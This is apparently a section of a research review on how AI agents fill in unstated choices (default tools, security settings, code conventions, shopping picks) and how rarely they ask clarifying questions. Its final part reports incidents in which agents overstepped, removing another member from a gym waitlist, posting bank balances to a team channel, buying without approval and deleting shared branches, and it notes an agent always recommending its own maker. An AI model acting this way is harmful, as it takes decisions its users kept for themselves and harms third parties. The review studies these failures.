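In 252 cases, 12% of all picks, the agent wrote the component itself instead of using an existing product ("custom code"). When asked to add feature flags, for example, it usually wrote its own small system, although companies such as LaunchDarkly sell one. Ong and Vikati reread 50 of the custom-code cases and judged about 80% to be genuine, so the real share is probably closer to 10%.

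Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories but was the most common pick in only the three shown above. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* wrongly says it was the most common pick in 12.

The picks were fairly stable. The same model gave the same answer in all three runs for 73% of prompts, and on average about four of the five phrasings in a category led to the same top tool. This resembles the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis found, in which repeated runs agree even though the instruction leaves the choice open. The type of project made more difference than the wording. For hosting, Claude Code picked Vercel for every JavaScript web project but Railway for 82% of the Python ones.

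### Newer models write more themselves

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the audit on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The table shows how often each model wrote custom code, overall and for caching (storing results for reuse).

| Model | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% |
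| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% |

The original audit reports 9.5% to 11.4% for the first three models because it divides by all responses, including those with no identifiable pick. Comparing those figures with the newer ones would exaggerate the rise, but the rise is still large when the denominators match. Amplifying attributes it to the newer generation of models. That is plausible, but the company collected the older models' data in February and Opus 4.8's in June, and Claude Code itself may have changed in between.

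Across 248 prompts, the two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. When a prompt asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 always recommended PostHog, while Opus 4.8 split its recommendations among three products.

In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable 5 named a product in the code or the summary that could replace its solution later. It named Redis, a widely used storage system, for all 16 of its custom caches. In one response, it explained that a simple cache suited a program running as a single process, and that the developer could swap in Redis once there were several. Stating this assumption tells the developer when the choice would stop being right. But Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, warn that an agent may add an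 outside library without mentioning it in its reply. They have registered a plan for an experiment on how completely Claude Code and Codex disclose such additions.

Different companies' agents also have different defaults. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents the same prompts in 12 categories. The agents had the same top pick in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Codex recommended Statsig, a feature-flag service, 27% of the time, while Claude Code never did.

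### The same question in Chinese

A request also carries information that the person didn't mean as an instruction, such as the language they wrote it in. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked three agents the same 60 questions in English and in Simplified Chinese. The agents were Claude Sonnet 5 and two from Chinese companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its maker's own harness. The questions didn't mention China, but they covered areas where Chinese companies compete with Western ones, such as maps, text messages and payments.

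| | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from companies that mainly serve China, English question | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| The same, Chinese question | 19.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Top pick changed with the language | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top pick changed when the researchers repeated the question | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

The last row, calculated from the study's figures for agreement between runs, helps interpret the row above it. About two thirds of Claude's changes between languages, and more than half of the other two models' changes, would be expected from simply repeating the request in the same language. The rise in Chinese products is much too large to be explained by this variation between runs.

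It is debatable whether the agents were right to respond to the language. A question in Chinese is some evidence that the developer's customers are in China, where some Western services don't work, but the developer could equally be in Singapore. Kimi and GLM gave separate recommendations for the Chinese and overseas markets in about 58% of their Chinese answers, compared with 28% of Claude's. Separate recommendations leave the decision to the developer, who is the only one who knows where the customers are.

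In one category, the question was which company's language model to build on, and the prompts didn't specify a supplier. Claude Code recommended Anthropic, its own maker, in all 60 answers. Kimi and GLM never recommended their own makers in English but did so in about half of their Chinese answers.

### Security that nobody asked for

Some defaults matter more than a choice between two good products. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and an admin area, in six steps. The prompts specified the features but left most of the security choices open. The researchers ran six sessions with each agent, then tested the finished programs with 33 scripted tests. Of these, 25 checked stated requirements and eight checked protections that nobody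 had requested.

Claude Code stored passwords with the bcrypt library in every session, while Codex always used functions built into the programming language. Ong and Vikati consider both approaches sound. Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens in two sessions, and one of those versions had weaknesses that a reviewer would need to catch.

Claude Code and Codex scored almost the same on the unrequested protections, at 41.7% and 39.6%. Every program prevented attackers from finding out which e-mail addresses had accounts. None limited repeated login attempts or set any of the three security headers the researchers looked for, which tell browsers to block certain attacks. Only three of the 12 rejected weak passwords. Five automatic scanning tools found no problems in any of the programs, because these tools look for faulty code, not missing safeguards.

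The sixth prompt asked the agents to configure the application for production, so many professionals would have expected a limit on login attempts. Someone who knows to ask for one could do so in a sentence, so the people most exposed to this default are those who don't know there is a decision to make.

### How existing code changes the choice

All of these audits used new projects, but agents often work in existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) tested what happens when an agent's default conflicts with the code around it.

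The researchers built a small Python web service for managing tasks and projects, and asked agents to add a function that returns one task. The request left open a choice between two working implementations, such as returning a task's ID as a number (`1`) or as text (`"1"`). The researchers studied six such pairs, covering names, data formats and code structure, and their tests accepted either version. The four agents were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. Each agent ran every condition 15 times.

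When the researchers removed all the comparable code, the four agents defaulted to the same version in each of the six pairs in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing functions used the opposite version, the agents followed them, also in 359 of 360 runs.

The researchers also tested changing only some of the files. Three of the existing functions dealt with tasks, as did the one the agent had to add, and three dealt with projects. The table shows how often each agent adopted a designated alternative as more files used it, averaged over the six pairs. The percentages are calculated from the counts in the preprint.

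| Files using the alternative | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One task file | 32% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| Two task files | 53% | 24% | 54% | 62% |
| All three task files | 92% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| All three project files, no task files | 7% | 0% | 2% | 6% |

For five of the six pairs, the alternative was the version agents didn't choose by default. Opus 4.8 needed the most examples before it changed, but every agent gave far more weight to the task files than to the project files. Some had certainly read the project files, because Sonnet 4.6 discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of the 45 runs where project files used text IDs.

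Which file held the example also mattered. When two task files returned text IDs, GPT-6 Sol switched to text in none of 15 runs or all 15, depending on which two files they were. The influential file was usually the one that lists tasks, possibly because listing tasks is similar to returning a single task, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the runs with existing code, the request asked the agent to follow the project's conventions, which weakens the conclusion that agents follow existing code of their own accord. That general instruction covered the choice, even though it didn't mention IDs. The experiment shows more clearly that agents interpret "the project's conventions" by looking at the nearest similar code and mostly ignoring the rest.

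Zhu and colleagues then tested how a person could override the existing code. All six functions used one version, and the researchers asked for the other by stating a rule, showing a short code example, or both. The rule specified which version to use and that it took precedence over the existing code. They tested only two agents, on two of the pairs. They counted a run as a success if the new function worked and used the requested version.

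| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Code example only | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Written rule only | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Rule and example | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

GPT-6 Sol treated an example as an instruction. Sonnet 4.6 usually didn't, and it never switched to text IDs because of an example alone. Both models followed a rule, whether the researchers put it in the request or in the standing instructions file that the harness loads at the start.

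The results were similar in four public projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. A rule in the standing-instructions file raised success from 0 of 60 runs to 57 for Sonnet 4.6 and to all 60 for GPT-6 Sol. The experiments cover only small, easily stated choices, and the researchers already knew which choice the instructions left open.

### Shopping agents

Shopping is closer to the Lisbon example, because the agent picks from a page of options that someone else has arranged. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked agents based on several models to buy particular kinds of product. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings, reviews, and labels such as "sponsored" to measure how much each feature affected what the agents bought.

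A product's position strongly affected whether agents chose it. Every model favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. A product could therefore gain sales just by moving to a better spot. Agents responded to price, ratings and reviews in the direction one would expect of human shoppers, though some models were much more sensitive than others. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the platform endorsed.

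A buyer who sets no price limit leaves the trade-off between price and quality to the model, and models differ in how they make it. The platform and the sellers also have some influence. Allouah and colleagues found that small changes to a product's description, written by another AI agent to appeal to AI buyers, could substantially increase the seller's share of purchases.

### Where defaults come from

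When nothing in the context favours one tool over another, a model's choice depends on the probabilities it learned in training, so it will usually pick the most probable option run after run. Ong argues that this is the main source of coding agents' defaults, and that these defaults drift towards whatever is most common in the training data. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. As Ong and Vikati acknowledge, a tool may be common in the training data because it is good. Zhu and colleagues point out that each of their six defaults was also the most direct way to write the code, such as returning an ID in the form the database stores it.

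Ong and Vikati also found that newer models picked newer tools. For the library that connects a web app to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 chose the more recent Drizzle every time. Ong and Vikati attribute this to more recent training data, but according to Amplifying's later edition, both models have the same training cutoff, August 2025, so a later cutoff can't explain the switch. The cause may instead be a different mix of data or a change in the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour using feedback.

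The February audit separates the effect of the model from that of the harness, because all three models ran in the same version of Claude Code. Comparisons between Claude Code and Codex can't separate them, because the model and the harness change together. The harness includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Ong calls these prompts neutral because the published extracts from Claude Code's prompt name no products. But the extracts include instructions to imitate the existing code and use the libraries already there, which could by themselves produce much of the behaviour that Zhu and colleagues observed. A prompt that is neutral about databases may also not be neutral about everything else. Ong and Vikati couldn't see the prompts that the agents used in the language comparison, so they can't tell whether Claude Code's preference for Anthropic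 comes from the model or from its instructions.

The working environment is easier to study because researchers can change it while keeping the agent the same, as in the experiments with existing code and the comparison of Vercel and Railway. In the security test, both agents met 92–96% of the stated requirements when they built on FastAPI, a Python framework, but averaged 73–75% on Next.js, a JavaScript one. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to checks that FastAPI performs automatically, so choosing FastAPI settled several security questions even if the developer didn't realize it.

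Practical obstacles can also determine what an agent chooses. In one Fable 5 run, the agent wrote its own login system because Supabase, which it would otherwise have used, required an account and keys that only a person could create. Ong suggests that Codex's usual environment has a similar effect, since it comes with certain tools installed and cuts off network access while the agent works. But the network restriction doesn't explain why Codex relied on built-in functions in the security test, where both agents had the same network access.

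### When many people delegate to the same models

None of these studies followed a large group of people over time, so the consequences of shared defaults have to be inferred. If 1,000 developers each asked Claude Code to add payments without naming a provider, about 910 would get Stripe, at the rate in the February audit. Any of them could have had another provider by naming it, but one default would have settled the choice for almost all of them.

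One probable consequence is correlated mistakes. If 1,000 developers each forget to limit login attempts, some of their human contractors will add the limit anyway. If the developers all use an agent that never adds it, all 1,000 applications will lack it, and an attacker who finds one can expect the others to be similar. Lulla and Zhang also argue that an agent that favours one library spreads that library's benefits and flaws across many projects, which no single developer's decision would do. Writing custom code avoids the shared library, but copies of the same model may well write the same weakness into that code.

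Defaults can also change for everyone at once, as when Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle where Sonnet 4.5 had mostly chosen Prisma. An update to another company's model could affect the makers of these tools more than anything their customers decide.

An early default may last within a project. If an agent picks a format in an empty project and later agents copy the nearest similar code, the first choice will look like a deliberate convention. Ong describes a possible loop on a larger scale, in which agents recommend a tool, developers publish more code that uses it, and later models learn from that code. He says Amplifying hasn't measured this.

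The effect may be smaller than these examples suggest. The audits have no human comparison group, and developers also tend to choose popular tools, so agents' choices may be no more concentrated than those of the people they replace. Popular tools also have the advantage that many people maintain them and know their faults. Agents from different companies don't share all their defaults, and the same agent adapts to the project it is working on. In the shopping study too, models often favoured different products, though demand sometimes concentrated on a few. To find out whether delegation makes choices more uniform, researchers would need to give people and agents the same open requests and compare how widely their answers vary.

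## Whether agents notice missing information and ask

A person can overrule an agent's default only if they know there was a choice, and the most direct way for them to find out is for the agent to ask. In the experiments that removed information from instructions, agents often didn't ask. Agents in AM-Bench asked in 5% to 32% of runs, depending on what was missing. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents, and two of them almost never asked on the largest set of shortened questions.

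These rates don't show whether an agent failed to notice the gap, asked a question that didn't help, or made poor use of a good answer. Experiments since 2025 have tried to test these abilities separately.

### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and change requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators had already checked that each issue contained enough detail to be solved. The researchers had GPT-4o write a short summary of each issue that described the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to fix it.

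To test whether agents notice missing information, they gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, along with permission to ask questions. They worded the permission in three ways, telling the agent to ask if anything was unclear (neutral), to check carefully that it had everything before starting (moderate), or that success depended on having all the details (strong). In each cell below, the first figure is the share of vague issues on which the agent asked nothing, and the second is the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

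| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Encouragement helps only if the agent asks more about vague issues without asking more about complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that improved on both counts under the strong wording. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when encouraged, so the prompt made it more willing to ask but no better at noticing gaps. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

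Gaps in real issues are probably harder to spot than these. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, and found that the real issues contained more code, error messages and links. An issue can include a full error message and still omit information the agent needs.

Agents may also recognize a gap without acting on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which people had marked as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each one was ambiguous in another. The table shows results for five of the models, without retrieved documents.

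| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognize the ambiguity but don't show it. The middle column, calculated from their accuracy figures, weakens that conclusion because GPT-4o also judged most clear questions ambiguous. Much of its apparent recognition is therefore a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when asked about ambiguity. If it had asked for clarification each time it gave that answer, it would have interrupted more than half of the people whose questions were clear. The models are also old now, and they were answering trivia, not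 doing a task with tools.

### Asking the right question

Once an agent decides to ask, its question has to be about the missing fact. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 419 programming problems. Annotators deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem, an average of 1.65, and wrote down the question that would recover each piece. A model could either submit code or ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each question with the annotators' hidden list. If the question matched, the model received the deleted information. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous.

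The researchers' main score rewards asking the listed questions early. If hᵢ is 1 when the i-th question matches a listed one that the model hasn't already asked, and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

divided by the highest value the model could have reached with the number of questions it asked. On a problem with two gaps, a model that asks one irrelevant question and then one listed question gets 0.63 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.39. The measure is lenient about stopping early, because a model that asks one good question and then writes code scores a perfect 1 even if two other gaps remain.

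| Model | Questions per problem | Question score | Correct, complete problem | Correct, after its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

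Even on problems with a single gap, the best model asked the right question only 30% of the time. On problems with two gaps, no model found both more than 8% of the time.

Fang and colleagues conclude that being good at coding doesn't make a model good at clarifying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this conclusion, since it coded well and rarely asked questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best coder among the models without extended reasoning and also had the best question score, so six models are too few to establish the general claim. Correct code also isn't a reliable sign of good clarification. Missing information lowered Claude's score by about as many points as DeepSeek's, though Claude asked a fifth as many questions. Claude may have guessed well or remembered the problems, which came from a public collection.

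An agent that can inspect files can also improve its questions by reading the files first. In Ambig-SWE, the two Claude Sonnet models searched the code, then asked roughly four questions each, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, including some that the code would have answered. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know, while Llama 3.1 asked vague questions, such as whether there was a workaround.

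Models that rarely ask for clarification can still ask useful questions. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 211 mostly Chinese research questions that take several steps to answer. The questions contain 463 ambiguous points, where more than one candidate fits the description or the description contains a factual error. Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 0.07 clarification requests per question, but 89.5% of them led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 60.7% of its requests led to progress. Some of that difference is probably due to selection, since useful questions are easier to ask if a model asks only in the most obvious cases.

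### What an answer is worth

In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions and report that this improved performance on vague issues by up to 74%, the paper's largest gain. That figure must be relative to the same agent's success rate on vague issues when it couldn't ask, because no agent that asked fixed 74% of the issues. For example, an agent that went from fixing 23% of issues to 40% would have improved by about 74%. The paper is also inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 4's success rate after asking, which works out at about 62% from one table but appears as 41.8% in the text.

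An agent's success rate on underspecified issues is more informative when compared with its own rate on complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its rate on complete issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. By the researchers' measure, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information from their questions, yet Haiku 3.5 fixed 26.8% of issues and Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6%. Most of that gap reflects coding ability, since both reached a similar share of their rates on complete issues.

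Sometimes an agent gets an answer and doesn't use it. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, the model often searched the code for them anyway. It fixed 52.4% of the issues where it had this information and 55.4% of those where it didn't.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied the same question on longer tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated company, software repair and the use of many connected tools. Their method for removing information has three steps:

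1. A language model divides the instruction into pieces and rates how much each matters and how easily an agent could guess it. A piece gets priority if it is critical and hard to guess (criticality × (1 − guessability)).
2. The pipeline deletes one or two pieces, or replaces them with vague phrases such as "the file".
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The researchers call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds.

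Running trials is more convincing than relying on a researcher's judgement that something important is missing. The trials also reveal deletions that turn one valid task into another. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users, so the researchers discard that version.

Pu and colleagues produced 285 shortened tasks and tested four or five models on the tasks from each benchmark, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The results below are for the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

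| Model | Complete task | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first three models recovered more than half of the loss when they could ask questions. The remaining loss is probably smaller than it looks, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had already completed at least once in three attempts. This selection sets both models' baseline at 100%, and they would probably score lower if they repeated the tasks with complete instructions.

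Results varied much more on the software tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, though its success rate was already 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more also has diminishing returns, since on MCP-Atlas GPT-5.2 gained about half as much per question as the other models.

Tao and colleagues tested how search agents handle ambiguous points. At those points, agents that searched and then asked chose correctly 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed after little searching were right 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed were right 51.9% of the time. These figures are averages over nine models for single steps in a search. The best model answered only 43.1% of whole questions correctly.

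The 93.4% figure mostly shows that agents can use a decisive clue when they get one, because a good question released a clue that annotators had written to single out the right candidate. It doesn't show that asking would have fixed the other cases. The agents decided when to ask, so the three groups faced different problems. An agent may keep searching because the point is hard, which could explain why heavy searching looks slightly worse than a quick guess. In a separate comparison, prompting the agents to watch for ambiguity raised their average accuracy on whole questions from 28.6% to 33.7%.

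### Requests that take something false for granted

A request can also contain a mistaken assumption. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that there is exactly one such reservation. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that presuppositions make communication efficient but also let false information enter a conversation without anyone asserting it.

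The preprint *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act. A claim is settled if it is true in every situation that could have produced everything the agent has seen so far, refuted if it is true in none of them, and open otherwise. An agent may act only if each claim behind the request is settled, or the user has resolved it when asked, or the agent discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone.

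An agent can tell whether there is only one Sophia Silva from a complete list or a count, but not from a search tool that returns only the first match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the information available to the agent is the same whether one record matches or two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. It can avoid guessing when a customer has two reservations only by also questioning every customer who has one.

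They tested this with 16 tasks that each end in an irreversible action. The table shows how often agents took that action, for 36 earlier agents and the three newest Claude and GPT models in October 2026.

| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
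| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when the researchers asked for it separately, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. This is stronger evidence than the trivia results that agents can know something and fail to act on it, because the count was an explicit fact and not a judgement. The newest models always opened the other record when the tool counted it, and then held back, but they depended on the tool to signal it. The note about other matches also stopped them almost as often when there was only one record, so they lost some useful work.

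When a user states a false claim outright, agents can become either less or more likely to act. In one group of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty", while the record shows one item inside. Among the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, 28% of runs went ahead when it was false, compared with 67% when the folder held an item but the user made no claim. When the user said there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva but the records showed two, the share of runs that went ahead rose from 65% without the claim to 78% with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents checked claims about the record they were about to change and trusted claims about other records.

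Researchers modified 87 retail tasks from an existing customer-service benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code as the intended customer. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the tool so that it returned no account until the user's street address matched one. If the user knew their address, agents could no longer change the wrong account, and they completed as many tasks as when there was only one customer.

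### Why agents seldom ask

The most common explanation is that training rewards an immediate, complete answer. Su and Cardie argue that developers train models on responses that human raters find helpful, so a model learns to hide its doubts if raising them doesn't earn a high score. Their experiment didn't test this, because it compared finished models rather than ways of training them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had earlier conjectured, in *CLAM* (2022), that the text and dialogues used in training contain few clarifying questions, but they also left this for others to test. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without a reward for good questions. Researchers have trained models to ask, but success at this wouldn't show why the models didn't ask before.

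Benchmarks may encourage the same habit when an agent that stops to ask scores no better than one that guesses wrong, as in AM-Bench. Qwen 3 Coder offers some suggestive evidence. In Ambig-SWE, it followed a fixed routine for solving SWE-bench issues even when the prompt told it that the user had hidden details, so the researchers had to add a separate stage in which it could only ask questions. They suspect that its training, which they couldn't examine, favoured finishing tasks.

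The evidence for the influence of the prompt and the tools is much better, because researchers assigned these themselves. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts with the first description and 124 with the second. On a measure of partial progress, its gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

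Having documents to read can also make a question look answerable to a model. When Su and Cardie added retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The documents didn't consistently help the models recognize ambiguity. This may matter more for agents than for chatbots, because agents nearly always have material to read.

More reasoning helps in some cases. It barely changed how often models asked questions in ClarifyCodeBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. But when Zhao and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%, and it almost stopped acting on the wrong evidence. One plausible reason for the difference is that the model could find the second record itself,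 while only the user knew the sentence deleted from a programming problem.

People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looks at conversations in which one person, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to build. When an instruction such as "the same thing" could mean several things, the builders usually went ahead on an assumption, whereas a language model given the same conversation asked. One builder then discovered that a lot of work had to be mirrored. Guessing is sensible when the architect is watching and can object at once, but less so when the person has left the agent to work alone.

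### What simulated users can and cannot show

None of these experiments had a real person answer the agent's questions. In Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o played the person who had reported the bug. It had the complete issue and the names of the files to change, and replied "I don't have that information" to anything else. The comparison is fair because every agent questions a simulated user with the same knowledge and patience. It tests whether an agent can get information that the simulated user has.

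Tests with simulated users can't show how often a real user would know the answer, or how many questions they would put up with. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may lack the variety and noise of real replies. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, and the most common was combining several questions in one, though a busy person might well prefer that to being interrupted several times.

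Whether asking works can depend on what the user knows. In two thirds of Zhao and colleagues' retail tasks, the simulated user originally had only a name and a zip code, which matched two customers. When the search tool returned both accounts, giving the user a street address raised the share of conversations that finished without harming the other customer from 33.9% to 41.6%. The two newest models changed an account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right account, and none followed an answer that did.

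Using hidden reference answers has a different weakness, because it assumes that the researchers' list of gaps is complete. In ClarifyCodeBench, a model that asks a sensible question that isn't on the list is told there is no ambiguity, which may be false. The model that compared questions with the list agreed closely with human judges, but this shows only that it applied the list consistently. Mitsui's reviews of programming requirements found many open points besides the inserted one, which suggests that such lists are often too short.

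Information listed as missing may also be deducible from the rest of the problem. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a stack starts with 100 cards, and each of at most 100 operations adds or removes one card. They deleted the sentence promising that there is always a card to remove, and when a model's program crashed, they attributed the crash to the deletion. But 100 operations can't remove more than 100 cards, so the promise was still implied. The program crashed because it started with an empty stack, although the problem still described 100 cards.

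The larger limitation is that a reference answer gives the simulated user a settled preference before the conversation starts, and the Lisbon traveller may not have one. Real people might also tell the agent to use its judgement. Pu and colleagues' simulated user does this only when asked about something other than the deleted information.

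## Incidents, usage records and surveys of people who delegate

Simulated users know what they want and always reply. Evidence about real people comes from reported incidents, companies' records of agent use, and studies that survey or observe people delegating work. An incident can show exactly which decision an agent took over, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the requests that went well. Usage records cover hundreds of thousands of sessions and can give rates, but only for events the software logs, such as questions and interruptions. Only the people themselves can say whether they got what they wanted, and the studies that ask them are small and rely mostly on self-report.

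### Decisions that agents took over

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, used an agent to book gym classes that fill up quickly. According to The Indian Express (2026), he was fourth on a waiting list when he asked whether the agent could move him higher. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude in the OpenClaw harness, removed the member who was first on the list. Bird told it to reverse the change, but it couldn't put the other member back.

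Bird's question didn't specify whether he wanted an answer or an action, or which ways of moving up were acceptable, so the agent decided both. Treating the question as a request wasn't absurd, since people often phrase requests that way ("Can you pass the salt?"). But its choice of method affected someone who had no part in the conversation, and removing one person would presumably have moved Bird only from fourth to third.

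Katherine Bindley's article for The Wall Street Journal, also published by Mint, describes several people who had recently started using personal agents. Shane Mac, who runs a startup, had one agent with read-only access to his bank accounts and another linked to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The first agent confused chat groups with similar names and posted his account balances to a team channel. It was unclear which group to post to, and the agent picked one without asking. Mac wrote afterwards that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He had believed that his personal and work setups were separate, so he probably thought he had already settled the question. Read-only access prevented the agent from moving his money but not from sharing what it read.

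Annica Benning asked her agent to suggest replacements for a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the shop confirmed the purchase of a bikini anyway. By her account, the agent needed approval only for credit card payments, and this purchase used store credit. So the agent made the decision to buy, which Benning had kept for herself.

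The same agent once booked her a dinner on an evening when it had information showing she had other plans. This time it told her what it had done, so she could have it cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive the $50-a-head fee. In another case, an agent collecting replies to a birthday invitation treated two children with the same first name as one. The boy's mother, Shalini Dinesh, found the mistake because she checked the list.

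Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases, adapted from the company's own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a name pattern, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Agents made mistakes with the same kinds of vague target in UnderSpecBench.

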